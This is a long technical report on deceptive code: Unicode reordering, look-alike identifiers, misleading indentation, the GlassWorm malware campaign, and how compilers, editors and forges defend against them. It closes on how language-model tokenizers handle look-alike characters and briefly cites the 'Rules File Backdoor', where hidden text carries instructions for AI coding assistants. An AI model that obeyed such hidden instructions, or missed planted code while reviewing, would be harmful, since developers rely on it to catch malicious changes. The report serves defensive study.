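Schneier (2014), in *Was the iOS SSL Flaw Deliberate?*, was less sure. He could easily imagine the line was an error, but wrote that one person could easily have added it deliberately and that he would have done it this way himself. He had "no idea" which it was, and noted that another security expert, Steve Bellovin, thought it would have been clumsy sabotage. One of Schneier's criteria for a good backdoor is that it is easy to deny, and a duplicate line is easier to deny than nested direction controls, which few people would type by accident.

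### What each family leaves in the file

The three families differ in how much a search of the stored characters can find, and in what only parsing the code can settle.

| Family | What is unusual in the stored characters | What requires parsing |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and invisible characters | Usually a control character or a character with no width, but ordinary Hebrew or Arabic letters can also reorder a line | Where each comment and string really ends |
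| Look-alike names | Often a letter from another script, but nothing if the trick uses l and I | Which definition each name refers to |
| Misleading indentation | Nothing | Which statements each condition controls |

In a project written entirely in English, a search for Cyrillic letters would find `ехр` at once. In a Russian project, the same search would also return thousands of legitimate names, and someone would still have to work out which ones look like another name in the program. The extra `goto fail` is easier to check because a reviewer who knows C's rule about braces needs only that line and the two above it to see that it has no condition.

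## How well do human reviewers catch such code?

Nobody appears to have directly tested, in published work, how well people catch bidirectional control characters or homoglyphs in code. The most direct test would give people ordinary code changes, hide reordered text or a look-alike name in some of them, and count how many of those they caught. Boucher and Anderson examined what editors and websites displayed, but only predicted what developers would notice.

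There is therefore no measured human detection rate to compare language models against for these two families. The closest evidence comes from experiments on badly indented code and ordinary security flaws, and from a few incidents in real projects.

### Reading badly indented code

Researchers have tested how indentation affects programmers since at least 1982, according to the studies listed in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022). The results depend heavily on the task. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) explains that an experiment will show no effect of indentation if people can complete the task without knowing where each block of code begins and ends. Indentation might still matter a great deal to someone who needs to find the end of a block.

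The same paper recommends that experimenters show code with an editor's default indentation and colouring. This makes sense in studies that aren't about how code is displayed, but it means participants never see misleading layout.

*Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021) is more relevant and tested small patterns that might cause people to misread code. It showed some participants a snippet containing a pattern and others a clearer version, then compared how many in each group answered correctly. It included two layout patterns, unlike an earlier experiment that left out spacing to avoid bias from formatting.

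In one pattern, the code had neither indentation nor braces to show where blocks ended, and most answers were wrong. Everyone who first saw the clearer version answered correctly. In the other, the indentation was wrong or missing but the braces remained. Only two answers were wrong, and the effect was not statistically significant.

These results support requiring braces, as some programmers proposed after Apple's "goto fail" flaw. They do not show how often readers would catch flaws like Apple's, because the snippets without braces had no indentation, whereas Apple's code had misleading indentation. Readers may do worse with code like Apple's, since they can at least see when indentation is missing and know to work out the structure themselves.

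The setting probably also made the task easier, because participants had only a short snippet and a question about it. A reviewer with several hundred changed lines has to decide which ones to examine that closely.

### Finding planted security flaws

Experiments on code review are closer to this situation. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) asked developers to review a code change online. The researchers had planted flaws in which the program failed to check its input. One allowed SQL injection, in which text from a user runs as a database command. The displayed code contained everything a reviewer needed to find the flaws.

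The welcome page said only that the researchers were looking for ways to improve code review. After the review, the researchers told participants that the study was about security and explained what a software vulnerability is. Participants could then look at the code again, unless they thought they had already found the flaw.

*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports that developers often missed a well-known flaw that was easy to detect, but many of those who missed it found it once they knew the change contained a flaw. These developers had the knowledge they needed but had not applied it the first time.

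A second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested whether a simple instruction would be enough to help reviewers find vulnerabilities. It had 150 participants, 71% of whom reported at least three years of professional development experience. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers tailored the checklist to the change and its flaws.

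If the eightfold figure compares probabilities, at most one in eight of the reviewers without the instruction found a flaw, since eight times any larger share would exceed 100%. If it compares odds, as results of this kind often do, the share could have been higher.

All these flaws were visible on the screen. Misleading indentation is too, so asking reviewers to check which statements each condition controls would probably help them catch it. But reviewers can't tell a Cyrillic letter from an identical-looking Latin one by reading carefully, so they would need another method, such as searching the file for unusual characters.

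The instruction effect also complicates comparisons with language models. A model told to look for deceptive code has an advantage over people given an ordinary review task, and that advantage may have nothing to do with how the model reads text. Many working reviewers are in the same position as the uninstructed participants, or a worse one, since most developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues said they had shifted their attention towards design and intent.

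### Recognising look-alike web addresses

The closest research on people's ability to spot homoglyphs is about web addresses. *Influences of Human Demographics, Brand Familiarity and Security Backgrounds on Homograph Recognition* (2019) studied how well people recognise look-alike addresses and whether their background or familiarity with the brand affected this.

Such results are hard to apply to code. Someone checking an address for PayPal knows what it should say and has a reason to be suspicious, but a code reviewer may be seeing a function name for the first time and have no correct version in mind to compare it with.

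The surrounding text may also affect whether reviewers notice a look-alike character. Suzuki and colleagues compared the shapes of individual characters, but noted that attackers usually put look-alikes inside words or sentences, which could change how people perceive them. They left that question for future research. Code contains many familiar words, and a letter that looks slightly odd by itself could easily go unnoticed in one of them.

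### The changed letter in curl

The curl project, which maintains a widely used open-source tool for transferring data over networks, had an unplanned test of its reviewers. The project's blog post *detecting malicious unicode* (2025) describes a pull request that the contributor James Fuller submitted to clean up a set of scripts. In one web address, Fuller had replaced an ordinary letter with a look-alike Unicode character.

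Fuller later revealed the change in a presentation. None of the project's human reviewers or automated checks had flagged it. The change could have caused serious harm, because one different letter can direct a program to a different website.

The post reproduces a similar case on GitHub, where a Latin g in an address is replaced by the Armenian letter co, which looks the same. The diff marks the address as changed, but a person cannot see what changed. The post includes questions a reviewer might ask: "Is it a flaw? Does it matter?"

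The reviewers may therefore have had a clue. They could not have identified the false letter by looking at it, but a line marked as changed that looks the same as before is odd enough to ask about. Some may have noticed the mark and assumed the change was harmless, such as an added space. According to the post, a careful attacker would make the swap alongside a real and expected fix, which would explain the mark.

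Reviewers lose even this clue in new code, because a diff marks every line of a new file as added, whether or not it contains a look-alike.

In one respect this was a better test than the laboratory experiments, because experienced maintainers were reviewing a real change to their own project and did not know they were being tested. But it was only one change, and it came from an existing curl contributor, so reviewers may have trusted it more than a stranger's. It shows that a whole team can miss a look-alike character, but not how often this happens. Curl has since added an automated check for unexpected characters.

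### GlassWorm

Criminals have used invisible characters on a much larger scale. Koi Security (2025) describes GlassWorm as the first self-spreading worm to target extensions for VS Code, a popular code editor. It steals cryptocurrency, as well as developers' passwords and access tokens, which let its operators put malicious code into more projects.

The security company Aikido first found the hiding technique in March 2025, in packages on npm, a registry for JavaScript code. In October it appeared in extensions on the Open VSX marketplace. iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* reported that attackers had compromised seven extensions with more than 10,700 downloads. Endor Labs' *Invisible Threats and the Blind Spots of Security* later put the downloads at more than 35,000. Open VSX declared the incident closed on 21 October, but Koi Security found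 three more infected extensions on 6 November.

By then the attackers had also reached GitHub. Makari (2026) reported in *Glassworm Is Back* that a much larger wave of attacks had hit at least 151 repositories there, apparently between 3 and 9 March 2026. The repositories included projects from Wasmer and the organisation behind OpenCode. The same technique appeared in two npm packages and a VS Code extension on 12 March.

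In May 2026, CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation cut the GlassWorm attackers off from the machines they had infected, according to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026). In October, however, *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) reported two malicious VS Code themes in a group of GlassWorm-linked extensions with thousands of installs.

### Which invisible characters?

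GlassWorm hid malicious code without reordering any text. The attackers stored the code as a long run of invisible characters inside a string, so the string appeared to be empty. In one extension that Endor Labs examined, the run was 6,492 characters long.

The attackers used variation selectors (U+FE00 to U+FE0F and U+E0100 to U+E01EF), which normally choose between different forms of the character before them. Many reports of the campaign mistakenly refer instead to the Private Use Area, a set of code points that Unicode leaves for people to assign to their own characters.

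Makari, in *The Return of the Invisible Threat*, calls the characters Private Use Area symbols, but the malicious line reproduced in the article uses the two variation selector ranges. Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* lists those ranges correctly but misnames them. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, distinguishes the two kinds but then describes GlassWorm as using the Private Use Area. SecurityWeek, reporting Koi Security's findings, identifies the characters as variation selectors.

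The mistake matters because a scan for private-use characters alone would miss GlassWorm's hidden text. A scan for bidirectional control characters would miss it too. Endor Labs notes that the Trojan Source research had led many tools to warn about suspicious control characters, but that common tools still largely failed to detect variation selectors.

### Running an empty string

Text inside a string does nothing by itself, so the attackers also needed code to recover the hidden program and run it. In the GitHub repositories, that code was visible. It called `eval`, which runs text as JavaScript, on what appeared to be an empty string. Running an empty string has no effect, so there is no good reason to write this.

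Makari says the `eval` stands out, but also that putting everything on one line left "almost no visual clue". Both claims seem fair. A JavaScript programmer who stopped at the line should have found it suspicious, even without working out what it did. But a tired reviewer might not have stopped there, since the line came at the end of a set of believable changes.

Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, was more pessimistic in Scientific American's *Open-source software has an invisible vulnerability. Hackers have found it*. He compared the method to a typewriter that hides a second message in tiny variations of ink colour, and said a person looking at it "isn't going to spot anything". But he also said that one line at the bottom typically tells the program to extract the hidden information. A reader could see that line, though not the information itself.

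Some extensions contained less code that people could read. In the one that Endor Labs analysed, compiled files handled the recovery on Windows and Linux, and people cannot read these as they would source code.

According to Makari, neither GitHub's website nor VS Code showed any sign of the hidden text in October 2025, although GitHub (2025) had announced a warning about hidden Unicode text that May. In the earlier extension attacks, some editors had displayed small markers beside the characters.

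### Did language models write the cover changes?

The malicious line often came with harmless edits that would reassure a reviewer. Makari describes documentation changes, new version numbers, small refactors and bug fixes that matched each project's style. There were more than 151 of these edits, which Makari argues is too many to have been written by hand.

Researchers suspect that the attackers used language models. Tom's Hardware presents this as the likely explanation, but Makari also suggests that they might have adapted the projects' earlier commits (saved changes). No one has published direct evidence, such as a prompt or a log from the attackers' machines.

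In a parallel attack, the attackers did not need a language model to produce believable changes. *ForceMemo* (Sharma, 2026) describes a wave that hit more than 240 Python repositories from 8 March 2026 and used the same cryptocurrency address as GlassWorm to pass on instructions. The attackers added malware to each project's latest genuine commit and kept the original message, author and author date. The altered commits looked genuine because they consisted mostly of the developer's own work.

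### Did anyone review the malicious code?

Many of the projects compromised by GlassWorm probably never had a chance to review the malicious code, so the attack doesn't show that hundreds of reviewers missed it. CrowdStrike says the attackers used stolen credentials to force-push the code into the main branches of more than 300 GitHub repositories. A force-push replaces a project's existing history with a new version, and someone with the right access can do it without opening a pull request, so no reviewer has to approve the change.

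CrowdStrike's account fits better than others with what is known about individual cases. The developer who alerted Aikido in October 2025, for example, had found changes in several repositories that were recorded in the history as his own. Scientific American gives a different impression when it says the attackers "submit" what look like small fixes, as does Tom's Hardware when it describes how the hidden text would look to a developer reviewing a pull request.

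The ForceMemo wave, by comparison, used no invisible characters. The attackers scrambled the malware but left it as visible text at the end of ordinary Python files, and it still got into hundreds of repositories. Hiding text from a reader adds little when the attacker can bypass review altogether, so the number of infected repositories does not measure how deceptive invisible characters are. In the attacks that did use them, they may have helped the code go unnoticed for longer after it arrived.

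People noticed some of these attacks, though apparently not by seeing the hidden characters. In the October case, the committer's email address was "null". Sharma reports that a Reddit user also found commits by "null" in most of their repositories. In one ForceMemo case, a commit's author date was in 2017, but the change was actually made in March 2026.

Automated tools and searches found many of the others. According to iTnews, Koi Security found the first infected extensions because one was behaving abnormally. Makari counted the 151 repositories by searching GitHub for the visible code that recovered the hidden program.

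### What people cannot see and what they overlook

A reviewer can miss deceptive code because the screen does not show that the code runs differently from how it reads, or because the reviewer overlooks something odd that is visible. Most known cases involve both to some degree.

| Case | Hidden from the reader | Visible to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| The web address in curl | Which letter had changed | In GitHub's diff, a change mark on an address that looked the same |
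| GlassWorm on GitHub | The program inside the string | A command to run an apparently empty string |
| The two `sayHello` functions | The difference between the names | Two definitions that seem to share a name |
| Apple's "goto fail" | Nothing | A second `goto fail` outside the condition |

Training, more time or a request to focus on security could help people notice what is in the last column, but they need a different display or a character scan to find what the screen leaves out.

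Whether reviewers can see hidden code also depends on the software they use. When Endor Labs opened a GlassWorm file in a code editor, the hidden program was invisible, but it was easy to see in a hex editor, which displays the stored bytes. Anyone testing human reviewers would have to report which editor or website the reviewers used, because the same people could do much better with another one.

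### Why known incidents are a biased sample

The public record contains only attacks that someone discovered, and GlassWorm was unusually easy to find once people knew about it, because it contacted outside servers, stole credentials and reused similar code in many places. A single look-alike name that weakened one password check would do none of these things and could remain in a project for years.

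Makari's count has the same problem on a smaller scale. The search matched a known pattern of visible code, so it would have missed repositories where the attackers wrote that code differently. Makari also calls the figure an underestimate because many affected repositories had already disappeared from GitHub.

Successful reviews are also missing from the record. A maintainer who sees a strange character and rejects the change may leave only a short comment, and the attempt is never reported as an incident. Nobody caught the letter in Fuller's experiment, and the curl project would have had much less reason to write about it if a reviewer had asked about the letter on the first day.

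Most of the detailed accounts of GlassWorm also come from companies that sell security tools. Their technical findings are useful, and several of the accounts agree on the main events. But these companies benefit when readers conclude that human review cannot work, and their reports contain much less about whether anyone reviewed the code before it was added than about what the malware did.

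## How did compilers, editors and forges respond?

Before publishing the attack, Boucher and Anderson gave software makers time to prepare. They sent the first confidential reports on 25 July 2021 and set a 99-day period of secrecy, ending on 1 November. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is simplest when a flaw belongs to one product and its maker can fix it. But this attack worked in almost every programming language, and in many of the editors and websites where people read code, so each organisation had to decide whether the problem was its own.

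### Nineteen organisations, nine promises

Boucher and Anderson contacted nineteen companies and organisations. Some maintained software that tests had shown to be affected, and others appeared to have their own compilers and build tools. All nineteen confirmed receiving the report, and nine eventually committed to releasing a patch. Eleven ran bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and five of those paid an average of about $2,246. Other recipients responded with "quick dismissal and references to legal policies."

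The dismissals seem to have resulted largely from how organisations sort incoming reports. Boucher and Anderson noticed that recipients tended to close a report immediately if it did not match a well-known, easily demonstrated kind of flaw, such as SQL injection. Their report matched poorly because the compilers and editors it described all worked as designed. Recipients took it more seriously when it named the specific products at risk.

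A CVE number would also have helped, since people are more likely to read a report carefully if it has one. But the affected supplier normally requests the number, and Boucher and Anderson were still trying to persuade suppliers that they were affected. The researchers then went to MITRE, which issues numbers as a last resort. MITRE issued two against the Unicode specification on 18 October, twelve weeks after the first reports and two weeks before publication.

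Two other groups helped more. CERT/CC, a coordination centre sponsored by the US government, accepted the case on 9 September, the day it received the report. It gave the vendors a private discussion board and brought in three more vendors. On 18 October, Boucher and Anderson wrote to a mailing list for the security teams of 21 operating systems. The list allows at most 14 days of secrecy. They found that companies selling Linux systems have the money and the motive to fix open-source tools that everyone uses.

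Engineers at the Linux company Red Hat wrote a defence against reordering for GCC, the compiler collection that includes gcc and g++. Before the attack became public, they experimented with ways to detect it (Red Hat, 2022).

The secrecy mostly held, although Boucher and Anderson later found that two recipients had publicly tried the techniques before the release date. On 1 November, Krebs on Security (2021) reported Anderson's estimate that about half of the organisations maintaining the affected languages had promised patches, while others were "dragging their feet."

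### Whose problem was it?

Boucher and Anderson want compilers to detect the attack by default, with an option to turn the check off. They concede that the flaw is strictly in the programming languages, not the compilers, but argue that a check in the compiler protects the most people. They also point out that most C compilers, including GCC and clang, already warn by default about any use of `gets`, an unsafe function for reading input.

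Opponents reply that a compiler's job is to compile code, not to protect programmers from every vulnerability. They would put the check in a linter, a separate program that looks for suspicious patterns in code, partly to keep compilers fast. The Java team called the attack an issue for code editors. LLVM, the project that develops the clang compiler, added checks to its linter but left them out of the compiler because of their effect on performance.

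The Unicode Consortium replied in the CVE entry for reordering, as copied at Vulners, that it had already documented this class of vulnerability and published advice on reducing the risk. It added that the Bidirectional Algorithm lets applications adjust how they display program text.

The opponents are right that the problem lies in the display, since the compiler reads the file correctly, but that doesn't determine where a fix would help most. A fix in one editor protects only its users, and the reviewers of a large project may use several editors. A compiler check protects all of them if the project compiles each change before accepting it. However, it covers only one language, while a forge can check every language it hosts. Anderson told Krebs on Security that he expected GitHub, GitLab and Atlassian, which owns Bitbucket, to detect attacks in languages whose compilers had no filter.

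Some teams denied responsibility and added a defence anyway. GCC's developers wrote "This is not a compiler bug" in *libcpp*, their proposal for the compiler's new warning. The Rust team described the cause in two ways on the same day. The version of its advisory that Openwall (2021) archived from a security mailing list calls the problem "a vulnerability in the Unicode specification", while the version on the project's blog attributes it to the way some software displays source code. Both versions say that the compiler, rustc, is not at fault, and both announce action.

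### Rust stops the build

Rust has the strictest of the compiler defences. According to the blog version of the Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021), the team started on a fix the day the report arrived and released it in version 1.56.1 on 1 November. The release added two lints, or rules that look for suspicious code, one for comments and one for string literals. By default, a file that triggers either lint does not compile.

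The advisory lists nine code points to look for, covering the embeddings, overrides, isolates and the characters that close them. A programmer who needs one of these in a string can write an escape sequence, a visible code that the compiler turns into the character. The compiler's error message suggests the right escape sequence.

Boucher and Anderson consider a total ban like this sufficient in most settings, but they prefer a narrower rule that rejects only control characters left open at the end of a comment or string. A total ban, they argue, penalises people who have a legitimate use for the characters in comments. An escape sequence doesn't help in a Hebrew comment that needs a control character, because nothing converts the sequence back into the character.

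Few Rust programmers seem to have been affected. Before the release, the team searched every package version ever published on crates.io, Rust's public registry, and found the characters in only five packages, with no malicious uses. According to Rust's current documentation, *TEXT_DIRECTION_CODEPOINT_IN_COMMENT*, the comment rule still denies these characters by default.

However, the Rust compiler does not check a package's manifest, the file that gives the package's name and version and lists the other packages it needs. Cargo, the tool that builds packages, got matching lints for manifests only in May 2026, four and a half years after the compiler. Lo (2026) notes in *Add deny-by-default text_direction_codepoint lints* that Cargo removes comments from a manifest on publication but leaves text-direction characters in its strings.

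Rust already had a defence against look-alike names. Before version 1.53.0, names could contain only characters from ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, so a Cyrillic Н could not appear in one. Version 1.53.0 allowed other characters and included protection against look-alikes. Boucher and Anderson tested that version and called its warning about the false `sayHello` "well-designed". The warning does not stop the program from building.

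### GCC warns about unclosed characters

GCC 12, released in 2022, added the `-Wbidi-chars` warning, which is on by default. GCC prints it when a comment or string ends while a bidirectional control character inside it is still open.

The attack uses an unclosed character to move text across the end of a comment or string. Red Hat's engineers tested the new warning on three of Boucher and Anderson's C examples, one for each type of attack, and it flagged all three.

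The first version of the warning was hard to use because GCC prints the suspicious line with it, and the control characters disguised the line there too. The engineer who tried it on the published examples had trouble understanding the results. Whenever a warning concerns the file's encoding, GCC now replaces unusual characters with visible codes such as `<U+202E>`. This shows which characters are present and displays the line in its stored order.

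By default, the warning ignores control characters that the programmer has closed. According to Boucher and Anderson, these can't distort code outside the comment or string that contains them, but they can still reorder the text inside it. A project that doesn't need control characters can choose a stricter setting that reports every one.

GCC's developers also had to narrow the warning after it flagged code in the office suite LibreOffice. That code adds a direction override to some of its text, but writes it as a visible escape sequence. The developers explained when they made the change that they knew of no editor that displays the escape sequence as the invisible character, so a reader is less likely to be misled. GCC now checks escape sequences only on request.

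The main difference from Rust is that GCC still builds the program. A project can turn any warning into an error, according to *3.9 Options to Request or Suppress Warnings* in the current GCC manual. Otherwise, somebody has to read the compiler's output, which can be long for a large build, and act on it.

### GCC no longer rejects the false name

In Boucher and Anderson's tests, version 7 of gcc and g++ could not compile the `sayHello` example because it did not accept a Cyrillic letter typed directly into a name, but newer versions do.

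GCC 10 removed this limit in 2020, letting programmers type such characters directly instead of writing them as escape sequences (Hyatt, 2020, *Document support for extended identifiers added to GCC 10 in changes.html*). The release notes show a variable named `π` and a function named `get_naïve_pi`. According to *1.1 Character sets* in the current manual, GCC still accepts these names unless the programmer asks for strict 1990 C or turns the feature off. GCC 10 was already available when Boucher and Anderson tested version 7, so newer versions of the compiler had lost this accidental protection before the attack became public.

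GCC's developers tried to add a check for look-alike names. On the day of the disclosure, Malcolm requested a compiler warning for them (*Implement warning for homoglyphs in identifiers*, 2021), and later that day posted a first version (*Initial implementation of -Whomoglyph*, 2021). That version caught the false `sayHello` because the compiler converted each new name to its Unicode skeleton, the standardised form described earlier, and warned if a different name already had the same one.

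The next day, Jelinek (2021), in *Initial implementation of -Whomoglyph*, objected that the check was in the wrong part of the compiler. Look-alike names are dangerous when a reader could mistake one for the other at a particular point in the program. That depends on each name's scope (the part of the program where it is valid), which the proposed check ignored.

According to Red Hat's post, if the compiler warned about every look-alike pair in a program, it would probably rule out many single-letter names, because a library the program uses may already contain a look-alike. If it compared only names in the same scope, it might miss some attacks. The engineer had no good solution, so could not get the warning into GCC 12.

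Urban, who had proposed identifier rules for C++, commented on Malcolm's request, calling Unicode's list of look-alikes "almost useless" by itself and recommending a check for names that mix scripts. That check would catch the Cyrillic Н in `sayHello`, but it would also flag the natural Russian names discussed earlier and miss a false name written entirely in Cyrillic. A good check would probably need to use the list, the scripts in each name and the name's scope.

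In November 2024 someone asked whether anyone planned a fix, and a GCC developer replied that they had not looked into why the project never included the patch. The request was still open in March 2026, with nobody assigned to it.

### LLVM's linter

LLVM put its defences in clang-tidy, a linter for C and C++. The contributor serge-sans-paille submitted two checks on 1 November 2021. *Misleading bidirectional detection* (serge-sans-paille, 2021) looks for control characters left open in comments and strings, much like GCC's default warning. *Confusable identifiers detection* (serge-sans-paille, 2021) looks for look-alike names, but compares them only if their scopes may conflict. This was LLVM's answer to the question of scope that had stopped GCC, but it risks missing attacks that cross scopes.

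Another check, LLVM's *misc-misleading-identifier*, deals with reordering caused by ordinary letters, which a search for control characters can't find. Its example has two variables named with Hebrew letters, alef, which holds 0, and gimel, which holds 12345. A later line creates a new alef and gives it gimel's value. Because Hebrew is displayed from right to left, the two names appear swapped, and the line seems to create a new gimel with alef's value, 0.

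The check finds this by reporting names that contain right-to-left characters. That may suit a project written in English, but a team that uses Hebrew or Arabic names would get warnings about ordinary names and would probably turn the check off.

Clang-tidy has a more complete set of checks than GCC, but a project has to run clang-tidy and choose to use them. Compiling with clang alone does not run them. Everyone who upgrades GCC gets its reordering warning.

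### Java, Go, Python and others

Boucher and Anderson report no defence in Java's compiler, since the Java team thinks editors should deal with the problem. After the disclosure, they found an older issue in Go's public repository that described something like the stretched-string attack but had not led to a patch. They report no change to the Go compiler or the Python interpreter, though Viktorin's 2021 guide to Unicode's risks explained the problem to Python programmers.

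The code analyser for Dart, a language from Google, has a check called *text_direction_code_point_in_comment* that covers both comments and strings. Its example is a harmless label with one hidden character at the start and another that closes it at the end. The analyser reports both characters, although GCC's default setting would allow such a pair.

JavaScript programmers can add a similar check to their linter by installing a security plug-in. According to *Detects trojan source attacks that employ unicode bidi attacks*, the rule produces a warning under the plug-in's recommended settings.

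By 2023, no language had changed its specification to prevent the attack. A specification defines which programs are valid, so a new compiler could follow it exactly and still accept the attacks that Rust's compiler now rejects.

### The indentation warning

Defences against misleading indentation developed separately from the response to the 2021 disclosure, which did not cover it. According to the GCC manual, `-Wmisleading-indentation` warns when a condition or loop has no braces and the statement after its body is indented as if it were part of that body. Apple's second `goto fail` fits this description.

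The warning works only for C and C++ and is off by default. The `-Wall` option turns it on along with a large group of other common warnings. GCC also skips some code whose layout is a poor guide, such as code that appears to be machine-generated.

Tabs cause another problem because editors display them at different widths. When a file mixes tabs and spaces, GCC treats tab stops as eight columns apart unless the programmer sets another value. In an editor that uses four, two lines may therefore look equally indented when GCC calculates different indentation for them.

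Formatters offer a more thorough remedy. They rewrite a file's layout to match its structure, so they would move Apple's extra line to the left and show that it is outside the condition. This helps reviewers only if the formatter runs before the review.

### Unicode's advice to editors

The Unicode Consortium kept its control characters and wrote more advice on using them safely. Boucher and Anderson report that after the disclosure, members proposed a working group on the problem. Leroy, Davis and colleagues published the source code guidance cited earlier, first in 2022 and then as a full standard in 2024.

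One recommended approach avoids banning any characters by using the freedom the Bidirectional Algorithm already gives applications. An editor that understands a programming language can lay out each comment, string and name as a separate block and keep the blocks in their stored order. A control character inside a comment then doesn't change how the code beside it is displayed. This also works for ordinary Hebrew letters, so the Ada loop from alef to tav would appear with its two ends in the right order.

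Such an editor needs a grammar for every language it displays, which is harder to implement than a search for nine code points. Most of the fixes that Boucher and Anderson describe are simpler and make the control characters visible.

### What editors show now

By 2023, Visual Studio Code marked both bidirectional control characters and possible look-alikes by default. It had revealed neither in the 2021 tests.

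Emacs highlights text where control characters seem suspicious. This spares people who write Hebrew or Arabic from constant markings, but it depends on Emacs detecting the suspicious uses. Vim needed less work because it already showed the control characters on most systems.

These markings are most useful to the person who opens the file in an editor. If a contributor pastes in a code sample from a website, the editor can reveal a hidden character before the contributor submits the code. A reviewer who reads the change in a browser depends on the forge to reveal it.

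### What forges show now

All three major forges changed their websites after the disclosure. GitHub added a warning banner to files with bidirectional control characters and made the characters visible as code points. Bitbucket also displays the code points. GitLab marks possible look-alikes as well as bidirectional control characters. These changes help with every language, including those whose compilers have no defence.

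In May 2025, GitHub added a broader warning for files that contain hidden Unicode text, whether or not the text changes the order of a line. GitHub explained that hidden characters can make code look one way and "be interpreted another way, especially by AI". The announcement refers readers to Pillar Security's research on the "Rules File Backdoor", an attack in which hidden text contains instructions for AI coding assistants.

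The new warning indicates that a file contains hidden characters, but readers still have to find and assess them. GitHub recommends opening the file in an editor that displays them, such as Visual Studio Code, and checking that each one is necessary. This would not have helped with GlassWorm's files that October, because neither GitHub's website nor Visual Studio Code revealed the hidden text.

### Rules that projects set for themselves

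A project can also reject unusual characters without waiting for its compiler or forge to do so. *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, Boucher and Anderson's summary, recommends that build pipelines, which automatically compile and test each change, produce errors or warnings too. A pipeline can search the files first and stop if it finds a forbidden character.

The Rust team gave similar advice to people who could not upgrade, and told them to search their dependencies as well as their own code. Red Hat published a script that searches a whole repository for the characters used in reordering.

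Stricter rules allow only ASCII characters in names. More than a year before the disclosure, *Only allow ASCII identifiers* (2020), a proposal for the cryptocurrency software Bitcoin Core, suggested building the software with the GCC option that enforces this. With that option, GCC 10 rejects the `π` from its release notes and would also reject the false `sayHello`. The option does not affect comments or strings.

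After Fuller's experiment, curl added an automated check that scans whole files and fails any change that adds non-ASCII characters, except for a short list of allowed characters and some exempt files. It would have caught the look-alike letter in Fuller's web address, which a compiler's check for look-alike names would have missed.

This rule is practical for curl because its files are almost entirely ASCII. Red Hat's engineer similarly found that GCC's own source code had non-ASCII characters only in comments, mostly in contributors' names. The engineer admitted to a likely "Anglocentric bias", having never needed non-ASCII characters in code.

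### What is still exposed in 2026

The table shows how these defences apply to each kind of deceptive code. The entries for Java, Emacs, Vim, GitLab and Bitbucket are as of 2023.

| Layer | Bidirectional control characters | Other invisible characters in strings | Look-alike names | Misleading indentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers | Rust blocks; GCC warns if left open; Java untouched | Untouched by these Rust and GCC checks | Rust warns; GCC untouched | GCC warns with `-Wall` |
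| Linters | clang-tidy, Dart's analyser and a JavaScript plug-in warn | Untouched by these checks | clang-tidy warns | Depends on the linter |
| Editors | VS Code and Vim show; Emacs shows suspicious uses | VS Code shows some | VS Code shows | Untouched by the 2021 fixes |
| Forges | GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket show | GitHub warns about some | GitLab shows | Untouched by the 2021 fixes |
| ASCII-only scans | Block | Block | Block, except those that use only ASCII | Untouched |

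The first column is the fullest because vendors were responding to a specific attack that used a short list of characters. The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver correctly told Krebs on Security that the attack had "a very easy signature to scan for". But the list of characters leaves out those that the GlassWorm attackers used.

Protection against look-alike names is weaker and varies by language and compiler. For example, the same look-alike name triggers a warning in Rust but not in GCC. Checks on names also don't cover strings, including web addresses.

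Even the better defences work only if people use them. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Krebs on Security that some risk would remain "for a while at least" because some people rarely update their tools. Others have current tools but do not turn on the optional checks. Without `-Wall`, for example, GCC can still compile a line like Apple's second `goto fail` with no warning.

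## What does a language model receive when it reviews code?

The warnings that editors and code-hosting sites added after 2021 appear on screen, but a language model reviewing a change usually receives plain text, without the font, the colours or GitHub's warning banner.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the code into tokens and replaces each token with a number. The model looks up each number in a table of values it learned in training and works from those values. It doesn't receive the shapes of letters, so a Latin H and a Cyrillic Н start out as unrelated as any other two characters.

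### How a tokenizer splits a name

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, described in *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with single bytes. It merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new piece, and repeats this many times. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. A common word usually becomes one token, and a rare word usually becomes several.

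GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a public tokenizer with 50,257 tokens. *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows that it turns "Hello world" into two numbers, 15496 and 995. The first stands for "Hello", which in UTF-8 is the five bytes 48 65 6C 6C 6F. Replacing the H with the Cyrillic Н from the false `sayHello` gives six bytes, D0 9D 65 6C 6C 6F. Token 15496 no longer matches, so the tokenizer builds the word from other tokens. Likewise, no token that contains a Latin H can cover the changed letter in `sayHello`.

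*Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface*, by the developer paultendo, gives a similar example from tiktoken, OpenAI's public tokenizer library. The word "assumes" is a single token, but it breaks into smaller pieces if its first letter is a Cyrillic а. *SilverSpeak* (Creo and Pudasaini, 2024) explains that tokenizers rarely have a token for such a mixture because the text from which they learn their merges seldom mixes alphabets within a word. The model also assigns the resulting sequence a lower probability than the normal one.

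Words written entirely in Cyrillic can produce ordinary tokens. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the Qwen3 tokenizer splits the Serbian word Град ("city") into just two tokens, Г and рад. Older tokenizers had little Cyrillic vocabulary, but newer ones have learned common Cyrillic sequences from the web, according to *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026). Rarer letters may still be split into bytes. In a Ukrainian word shown in *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS tokenizer represents the single letter ґ as two tokens, one for each byte. Whether a false name produces unusual tokens therefore depends on the tokenizer and the letters, and an all-Cyrillic `ехр` in a Russian project may not stand out at all.

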